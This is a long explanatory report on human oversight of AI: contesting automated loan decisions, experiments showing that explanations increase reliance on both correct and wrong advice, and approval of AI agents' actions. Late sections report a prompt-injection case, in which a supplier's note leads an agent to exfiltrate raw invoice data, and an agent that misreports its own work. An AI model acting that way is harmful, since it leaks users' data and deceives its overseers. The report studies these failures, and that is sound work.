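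A California law of September 2026 deals with firing by AI alone. The protection such a rule gives workers will depend on how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as the AI's decision. If a signature is enough, an employer can comply without changing much.

### Correcting one decision

An explanation is most useful when the decision is based on a factual error. Marta can prove how long she has lived in her building, and her score then changes by simple arithmetic, without anyone having to judge whether the scoring system is fair.

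She is in a weaker position if the facts are right. Suppose she did move to the area last year and missed a payment because she was in hospital. She can explain this and ask an employee to take it into account, but she has no right to the loan, and the employee may look at the 33 points and refuse her again. The right to contest a decision gives her a second review, and its value depends on whether the employee is prepared to disagree with the software.

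Explanations also help only the people who ask for them. Thousands of others might, like Marta, have moved within their own buildings, and the agency could correct her file without checking theirs.

### Bias across many cases

An explanation of one decision cannot reveal a pattern across many. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and half of them arrived in the country within the past three years. The bank refuses 225 of the 500 recent arrivals (45%) and 100 of the other 500 (20%). A recent arrival who asks why she was refused is told that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. Every explanation the bank gives is true, but none shows that it refuses recent arrivals more than twice as often as other applicants.

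Even the percentages wouldn't prove unlawful discrimination. The bank could argue that people who have moved recently miss more payments. To test this, an investigator would need to know how similar borrowers from both groups repaid their loans, and no applicant can get that information by asking about herself.

People can pool the explanations they receive, as drivers have done in disputes with platforms. A consumer group that collected letters from 300 refused applicants might find that most of them had moved recently. But accepted applicants have little reason to send in their data, so the group wouldn't know how many recent movers the bank had accepted.

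Public bodies are better placed, because Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended by the omnibus, lets national bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination obtain documentation created under the Act. They get it through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. But there may be little to obtain before December 2027, when most of the duties to produce such documents for high-risk systems start. The omnibus also allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. FPF points out that for systems that are not high-risk, this is only a permission, so companies can choose not to look for bias.

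### Humans who follow the score

The other weak point is the word "solely" in Article 22. Suppose Marta's bank hires an employee to confirm each refusal. He sees the score, spends ten seconds on each file and agrees every time. The bank now truthfully tells Marta in its letter that a member of staff reviewed her application.

The EU's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Under their guidelines on automated decisions, which the CJEU cites in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In another of the Uber cases, the company deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers challenged this, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement Uber pointed to was hardly more than symbolic.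 *SCHUFA* helps too, because its test is how strongly the bank relies on the score, not whether an employee was present. But the case concerned a score from an outside agency, so a bank that builds its own scoring system could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

Article 86 avoids the problem of "solely" but creates another, because the bank itself describes the AI's role. It could write that the score was "one of several factors considered by our adviser", and Marta could not tell whether the adviser had weighed those factors or merely had them on his screen.

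She would need the bank's record of how often its staff depart from the score. If they had confirmed all of the last 2,000 refusals, she would have good reason to suspect that nobody was really reviewing them. If they had overturned 20 of them (1%), she could not tell from the rate alone whether staff relied too much on the score, because over-reliance shows only in the cases where the score was wrong.

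## How explanations raise reliance on right and wrong outputs alike

Experiments suggest that explanations tend to make an AI's output more convincing whether or not it is right. If Marta's bank tried to improve its reviews by showing the employee why each applicant got her score, he would probably follow the score more often, confirming more of the sound refusals but also more of the mistaken ones.

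### Kinds of explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) distinguishes three common types of explanation, based on features, counterfactuals and examples. Many AI systems also give confidence figures, and language models can write out reasons in full sentences. The table shows what each might look like for Marta, who scored 33 when the cut-off was 45.

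| Kind of explanation | What the bank's employee might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | Time at address added 3 points out of 30, and payment history 10 out of 25 |
| Counterfactual | With five years at her address, she would have scored 45 |
| Similar examples | Four past borrowers with nearly the same record, three of whom missed payments |
| Written reasons | "The applicant moved recently and has missed a payment, which suggests unstable finances." |
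| Confidence figure | The system is 78% confident that she would miss a payment |

Marta's score is a simple sum, so anyone who has the list of points can explain it exactly. More complex models need a separate explanation method, such as the widely used SHAP, which varies the features of a case and records how the output changes. The result is an approximation and can misstate what the model did.

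An explanation can reveal an error only if the reader has something to check it against. The employee could compare "3 points for time at address" with the move-in date on Marta's application form. The sentence about unstable finances gives him nothing to check, and it sounds equally reasonable whether or not the agency has her address history right.

### The experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how written reasons for AI advice affected the decisions of 257 students at a Chinese medical school. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that had answered 73.4% of the questions in the test bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test without AI.

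For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw the AI's advice and divided the points again. Half of them also saw an explanation. More accurate answers earned them more money and a larger donation to patients.

One question concerned a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack who needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right answer and fenofibrate 30%. In its explanation, it went through his test results and said that atorvastatin is a first-line drug for patients at very high risk, and that fenofibrate works particularly well on severely raised triglycerides, which he had. A student could agree with all of this and still not know which drug was the right answer.

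Khanna and colleagues defined accuracy as the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the overall effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

So explanations helped on average. If neither effect changed in size, they would help with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. But this counts a point lost on wrong advice the same as a point gained on right advice. If the lost point mattered more than about three and a half times as much, explanations would do more harm than good. That could happen in medicine if the AI mostly went wrong on unusual patients, for whom the wrong drug is dangerous.

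The loss is also less certain than the gain. Using a regression that allowed for differences between students, Khanna and colleagues estimated the loss at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.6.

Across all cases, students averaged about 68% without explanations and 71% with them. Explanations raised the average by bringing students closer to copying the AI, not by improving their judgement. This helped because the AI was better at the exam than they were. A student who had put all 100 points on its recommendation every time would have averaged about 73%.

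### When the student and the AI disagreed

Explanations made the most difference when a student's first choice differed from the AI's. The table gives the average probability of the right drug after the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
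| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who first chose the wrong drug gained almost 14 points from an explanation of right advice, while those who first chose the right drug lost more than 14 points from an explanation of wrong advice. This is a problem for Marta, because the bank's employee can protect her only by disagreeing with the score when it is wrong, and the explanations did the most harm to students who were right to disagree with the advice.

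The explanations also made students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by how much students concentrated their points on one drug, from 0.2 (an even split) to 1 (all points on one drug). When the AI was wrong, explanations raised average certainty from 0.840 to 0.886. A doctor who feels surer of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

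The paper also claims that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations raised the rate at which students changed their minds by more after wrong advice than after right advice. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because students more often already agreed with the AI when it was right and so had less reason to change their minds.

The effects may depend on the reader. With explanations, students who were relatively accurate but unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained 3.6 when it was right, a net loss of 0.7. Less accurate but confident students had a net gain of 9.9. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and in the regression, the loss from explanations of wrong advice did not differ significantly between the more and the less accurate students.

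### Adding percentages

Half of the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points in the group that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the group that saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues concluded that the probabilities made the harm worse.

Their figures also allow a more favourable reading. The difference between the two losses is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages did better than the others, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). Percentages seem to have given some protection, and explanations took away almost half of it. Part of the protection may have come from the AI's second choice, which was sometimes the right drug, rather than from doubt. When the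 AI was right, the percentages lowered accuracy by three to four points.

### A model of persuasive explanations

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If the AI recommends drug B, a student who knows that the AI is 73% accurate should multiply her belief in B by 0.73. She should multiply her belief in each of the other four drugs by 0.0675 (0.27 divided by 4), the chance that the AI would name B by mistake if that drug were right. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

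In the model, when the student sees an explanation, she also multiplies her belief in B by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation sounds, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway her. This factor is 1 when λq is 0, so the explanation changes nothing, and about 1.22 when λq is 0.2.

This extra step would be reasonable if explanations of wrong advice sounded worse, but the model assumes that q is on average the same for right and wrong advice. A language model writes its explanation to support the answer it has given, and it can do this fluently even when the answer is wrong. People seem to differ in this respect. Khanna and colleagues cite Graeber and colleagues (2024), who found that when people explained financial choices to each other, the explanations helped accurate information spread, partly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers.

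Khanna and colleagues used students' answers to estimate how much each student trusted the AI. They calculated how accurate the AI would have had to be for someone applying Bayes' rule perfectly to change their mind as much as the student did.

| AI's accuracy implied by students' answers | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

A simplified case with two possible answers shows what this means. A student is 60% sure of the right answer, and the AI recommends the wrong one. If she treats the AI as 73% accurate, her belief in the right answer becomes

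(0.60 × 0.27) ÷ (0.60 × 0.27 + 0.40 × 0.73) = 0.162 ÷ 0.454 = 36%.

If she treats it as 79.2% accurate, as students with explanations did when it was wrong, the result is

(0.60 × 0.208) ÷ (0.60 × 0.208 + 0.40 × 0.792) = 0.125 ÷ 0.442 = 28%.

She would favour the wrong answer even without over-relying, because a usually reliable adviser can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Over-reliance leaves her eight points worse off. Only about half of that comes from the explanation, since she would have been 32% sure at 75.8%, the level for students who saw no explanation.

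In the two-answer case, a student switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own answer is lower than her estimate of the AI's accuracy. So an explanation that raises that estimate from 75.8% to 79.2% changes the choices only of students whose confidence is between those two figures. A student who is 77% sure of the right answer would keep it without the explanation but switch to the AI's wrong answer after reading it. Other students make the same choice either way, though the explanation changes how sure they are.

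### How well the model fits

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that when the explained AI's advice was right, students treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Most of this gap existed without explanations, which added 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. Measuring the gap from the AI's actual accuracy of 73% is also a little unfair to the students. They were told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so a guess of 76% was not unreasonable.

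The central assumption, that explanations sound equally good for right and wrong advice, is plausible but untested, because nobody rated the explanations. The results for the two formats give some reason to doubt it. Among students who saw a single recommendation, explanations raised the implied accuracy of right advice from 90.2% to 94.5% but left that of wrong advice almost unchanged (80.0% without explanations, 78.6% with them). Explanations clearly made wrong advice more persuasive only among students who saw percentages, raising its implied accuracy from 71.7% to 79.7%.

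Readers may notice some bad explanations, but a correct explanation can still lead them to accept wrong advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied people analysing chest X-rays with AI support. They performed worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, the explanation misled them into agreeing. The study also found that written explanations led to over-reliance.

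### From students to policy

Khanna and colleagues often refer to "physicians", but their participants were students answering exam questions. They suggest that busy doctors would be even easier to sway, but experienced doctors might know enough to reject more of the wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 points when a biased AI advised them and explained its advice. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. But the 9.1-point drop includes the effect of the biased advice itself, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

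The exact figures from the student experiment are also uncertain. Another version of the paper, the undated *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, describes the same number of students and decisions but reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. It reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but these figures yield only about 1.9. Both versions report a gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong.

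The 2025 version estimates that explanations for all AI-assisted diagnoses worldwide would be worth $1.82 billion a year. It assumes 500 million such diagnoses, a cost of $11,000 per error, and doctors who respond as the students did. These are strong assumptions, and the estimate does not follow from them. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses would prevent 16.5 million errors, worth $181.5 billion at $11,000 each, about a hundred times the published figure.

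Khanna and colleagues also argue that giving explanations only to less competent doctors would be better, and they value this at $2.59 billion. This seems to be another mistake. Their estimate uses the 4.7-point gain among the less competent half, but the other half, without explanations, would gain nothing. The average gain across all doctors would be less than 2.5 points, below the 3.3 points from giving explanations to everyone. Withholding explanations from skilled doctors would raise the average only if those doctors did worse with them, but in the experiment the skilled and confident students still gained 2.3 points.

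The paper overstates what the EU's AI Act demands when it presents explanations for everyone as the Act's approach. A provider could probably comply with Article 13 through the instructions it gives the hospital, without showing doctors a written argument next to every recommendation.

The results matter less for explanations given after a decision, such as the one Marta can request from the credit agency. She is looking for a mistake and knows her own history, so she is better able to find one than a student facing an unfamiliar exam question. A fluent explanation could still persuade her to accept a refusal she should have contested, but none of these experiments tested people in her position.

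### Averages across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, it usually expresses effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation of accuracy were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be 0.9 percentage points.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early analysis of nine articles. Haag's meta-analysis covered 27. Both pooled people's accuracy on classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers, and included only experiments that gave each kind of help to a separate group.

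| | AI with explanations, compared with no help | AI with explanations, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16) |

Explanations therefore add little to the benefit of the AI's advice, and they may add even less than Haag's average suggests. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example from selective reporting, showed an effect of 0.28, while those with a low risk showed 0.05, which was not statistically significant. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, with estimates of 0.11 for highlighted features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

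Schemmer and colleagues counted some confidence figures as explanations, while Haag's "AI alone" comparison group included some systems that displayed a confidence score. Haag's three types leave out free-text reasons like those in the student experiment, so the average may not apply to language models that write out their reasoning.

Neither meta-analysis measured reliance. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong advice and the two effects nearly cancel out, as in the table of 100 decisions near the start of the report. In the student experiment, explanations would have changed average accuracy by just 0.7 points if the AI had been right only half the time and the effects for right and wrong advice had stayed the same.

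The effects behind these averages also varied widely between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit. Haag suggests that the outcome depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which is reasonable, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

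### Trust, responsibility and the price of cars

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues measured reliance directly and looked for its causes. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI advised all of them, and 102 also saw how individual features of the car had affected its answer. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

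Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average and corrected a wrong answer with its help 0.6 times, so they ended up with fewer right answers than they started with.

The explanations made the AI seem more transparent to participants, by 0.19 on the standardised scale that the researchers used for all their effects. Matschak and colleagues then examined how this impression was related to following wrong advice:

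- directly: −0.255
- through greater trust in the AI's competence: +0.211
- through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome: +0.217
- in total: +0.173

The direct effect is that, among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following wrong advice more often. These indirect effects add up to +0.428 and outweigh the direct effect.

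Matschak and colleagues found a total effect of 0.174 for right advice, almost exactly the same as for wrong advice. They stress that the pattern they found for wrong advice did not appear for right advice, because none of the separate paths was significant. But the similar total effects agree with the experiment on medical students, where those who found the AI more transparent relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong.

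The evidence that explanations caused this is weak, however. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the tasks. People who had just followed the AI several times may have been inclined to describe it as clear and competent. Seeing an explanation was only slightly correlated with following wrong advice (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Impressions of transparency and competence were also so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

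Responsibility still deserves more research because it could matter a great deal in reviews like the one at Marta's bank. An employee who sees a refusal as the system's decision has little reason to check it for errors, and a clear explanation may make the employee more likely to see it that way.

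## When explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the AI's answer easy to check. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment could hardly use their explanations this way, because judging whether atorvastatin suited the patient took the same knowledge as answering the question. But if an AI recommends an exit from a maze and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line goes through a wall.

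Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, built a theory on this difference and tested it in five maze experiments with 731 people. They argue that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking the answer clearly easier than doing the task alone and the person has a reason to check.

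### What a check is worth

A simplified version of the theory fits on one line. A person checks an answer if

p × b > c,

where p is how likely she thinks it is that the AI is wrong, b is what catching a mistake is worth to her, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose the bank employee who reviews Marta's refusal thinks that one score in 20 is wrong. If he can compare the credit agency's address record with her application form in a minute, he will do it if catching a mistake is worth more than 20 minutes of his time. If he had to request documents and spend ten minutes on them, catching a mistake would have to be worth more than 200 minutes. A good explanation lowers c, the time he needs for a check, by showing him where to look. It doesn't change b, the value to him of catching a mistake, which may be low because he may lose nothing when Marta is refused a loan over a wrong score.

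### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared several kinds of AI explanation with a bare suggestion. Online workers had to choose the correct exit from a maze with four exits, and an AI suggested one. The AI was right for 80% of the mazes. When it was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall.

| Explanation | Easy maze (10 × 10) | Medium maze (25 × 25) | Hard maze (50 × 50) |
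|---|---|---|---|
| Route highlighted on the maze | No difference | No clear difference | Less over-reliance |
| Route in words ("left, up, right…") | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Highlighted route that stops at the wall | Not tested | Not tested | Less over-reliance |
| Highlighted route that turns blue after the wall | Not tested | Not tested | No over-reliance |

The written directions gave the same route as the highlights, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves, which took about as much work as solving it. Explanations could help little on the easy mazes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had kept only those that every tester solved without help.

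The medium mazes are a problem for the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlights would reduce over-reliance on these mazes too, and afterwards suggested that the mazes were not hard enough. But in the fifth experiment, people gave up 17 more credits of their pay, out of 100, to get highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones. They evidently found the highlights useful, even though highlights had not clearly reduced errors. Unless researchers measure in advance how much effort checking takes, they can explain almost any null result by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard.

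The last row shows no over-reliance, but it covers only 15 people. Even if 18% of people sometimes followed a route that turned blue at a wall, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20. The result makes sense because the colour change makes it almost obvious that the answer is wrong, but a system that could reliably mark its own errors this way could also correct them.

The experiment on incentives offered 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. The AI was wrong about one time in five, so checking its answer was worth an average of 0.2 cents at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. At their basic pay of 20 cents a minute, people would earn those amounts in about half a second and half a minute. They over-relied on the AI less with the high bonus, as the theory predicts.

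These were ideal explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An employee who reads that Marta's record "suggests unstable finances" has no such mistake to look for. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few explanation techniques that people can check with much less work than doing the task by hand.

Over-reliance depends on more than how hard an explanation is to check. The written directions did not change over-reliance, whereas the explanations in the drug experiment increased it, probably because directions like "left, up, right" contain no argument. An explanation that is hard to check may do harm only if it is also persuasive.

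### Making people think first

Some researchers have tried to get people to check an AI's advice more by changing when it appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to question their first impressions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

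| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person found the ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: person found the ingredient | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals: person found the ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The paper does not report the third row, which follows approximately from the others because the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals. The forcing designs seem to have lowered people's success rate by about five points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong, so the overall result hardly changed. People without any AI found the ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, so the forcing designs made up less than half of the drop caused by wrong advice.

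People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not like them significantly less. Those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, they found both the right ingredient and its best replacement in 11% of cases instead of 2%. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. A bank that introduced such a design might help reviewers who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helps the others.

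Letting people ask for advice can backfire. In the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, participants who asked for the AI's verdict followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. When they asked for a similarity rating, they followed the AI less. Unlike a verdict, a rating leaves the person to decide whether two faces that are 60% similar belong to the same man.

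*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether leaving out part of an explanation also makes people think. In two experiments, 474 people had to find the shortest path through a network or correct the spelling and grammar of short texts. They saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze results better than the idea that people must be forced to think. In both the network and text tasks, people can check a suggestion against what is in front of them, and leaving out part of the explanation only makes the check harder.

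More elaborate prompts have done no better so far. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for diabetics, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six aids. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion led people to abandon 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone, and when it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 mistakes. Two of the aids were meant to make people reflect, one by having the AI pose questions and the other by asking people to state their own confidence. Neither significantly improved accuracy. Only 18 people tested each aid, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

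### Learning from the results

People may also need to find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which compared people working with an AI to the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 10 of these studies gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions.

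| | Effect sizes | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures are in standard deviations. Human-AI teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two partners alone. With feedback they tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no discernible difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

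That is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the two rows come from different experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. Feedback is easiest to give on tasks with clear, immediate answers, and explanations may also be easier to check on those tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other recorded differences between studies, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and so few studies gave feedback that one or two unusual experiments could strongly affect the results.

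The first row compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. People can make better decisions with the AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone, so this row doesn't mean that explanations made people worse either.

Feedback can also make people rely more on the AI. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and relied on the AI more after it had been right several times. This is sensible if the AI is good, but someone who sees 30 right answers in a row will be less prepared for the next one to be wrong.

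At Marta's bank, the employee gets little feedback on his decisions. He may hear about a loan he wrongly approved when the borrower stops paying, but the bank never learns that an applicant he wrongly refused would have repaid. He could review refusals for years without discovering that he was too strict, unless the bank occasionally had a colleague recheck a sample of them.

### Whether experiments create the problem

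The typical study in this re-analysis had one session of about 30 similar cases, with no practice and no feedback. People who will never see the task again, and who are paid the same however well they do, have little reason to examine the thirtieth case as closely as the first. Such experiments may therefore cause some of the over-reliance they measure. Berger and colleagues argue that the field has underestimated what people and AI can do together because it has mostly studied them under conditions that prevent learning. The bonus experiment with mazes also suggests that low stakes increase over-reliance.

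The objection is strongest for work in which people choose their cases, care about the outcome and discover their mistakes. A doctor treating her own patient fits that description better than a student answering exam questions for a small payment. But many of the jobs that regulators want humans to do closely resemble the laboratory. An employee who confirms loan refusals sees one similar file after another and rarely learns how any of them turned out. The experiments share these conditions, which make them poor evidence about doctors but may make them realistic for his job.

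### Answers from language models

How well a language model's explanation helps people catch errors also depends a lot on whether it contains anything they can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

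Both results fit the verification account. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare the answer with. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her lease allows pets and cites clause 14, she can read the clause. A contradiction is even easier to spot because it takes no outside knowledge. She can see that the chatbot said in one sentence that pets are allowed and in the next that they need the landlord's consent. But this clue may disappear as models improve. A better model contradicts itself less often, and its remaining mistakes will then look as consistent as its correct answers.

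The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. In the experiment with meals, people who also saw a message about how sure the AI was did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that showing confidence levels significantly improved accuracy, although participants had already seen each question twice by then. A confidence figure can help people decide which answers to check, but not how to check them, and it is useful only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. For the employee, "78% confident" is a reason to open Marta's file, but he would find the mistake in the address record.

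### Approving what an agent does

Users who have to approve an AI agent's action must judge it before it happens, often after the agent has taken many steps they did not watch. Approval is only one way to control an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who also restricted their agents in advance, planned the work with them, watched them as they ran and reviewed the results.

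An approval request may leave out what makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows how the agent made the file.

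Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
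| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the last display, the user would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and she could open the steps that proved it. This applies the verification account to agents, since the facts are the same as in the log but take less work to put together. People also decided faster with the linked display. Their rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower than with the log after adjustment, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the difference may be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more information. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with the log and the linked display, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

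The display's accuracy also depends on the software that works out the consequences. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 89.2% of violations. A user would get no warning of the violations it missed, and the tidy summary might reassure her.

Real agents make far fewer unsafe requests than the agents in the experiment did. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people respond as the volunteers did. The linked display would stop about three more unsafe actions than the short description, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours on the requests. That may be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but few people would put up with it for every command. The estimate probably also overstates the display's benefit, because people who almost never see an unsafe request have less reason to look for one.

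### Work that looks finished

Users also have to judge the work an agent returns. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that the checks missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

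People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of that difference is the time needed for the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. Feedback may have helped them check, but practice could also explain the improvement.

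Showing people more of what the agent did is not enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, a participant used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent reported that it had put three items in the basket, and he believed it, but there were only two. In later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. A flow chart of the agent's process made this impression easiest to form, and people found the fewest errors with it.

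The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these figures are rough.

### How often people approve without reading

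Data from real use suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

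The 97% approval rate does not show how many requests people approve without reading. Anthropic says that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a user who read every one carefully might approve just as many. A test can detect careless approval only if it includes requests that people ought to refuse.

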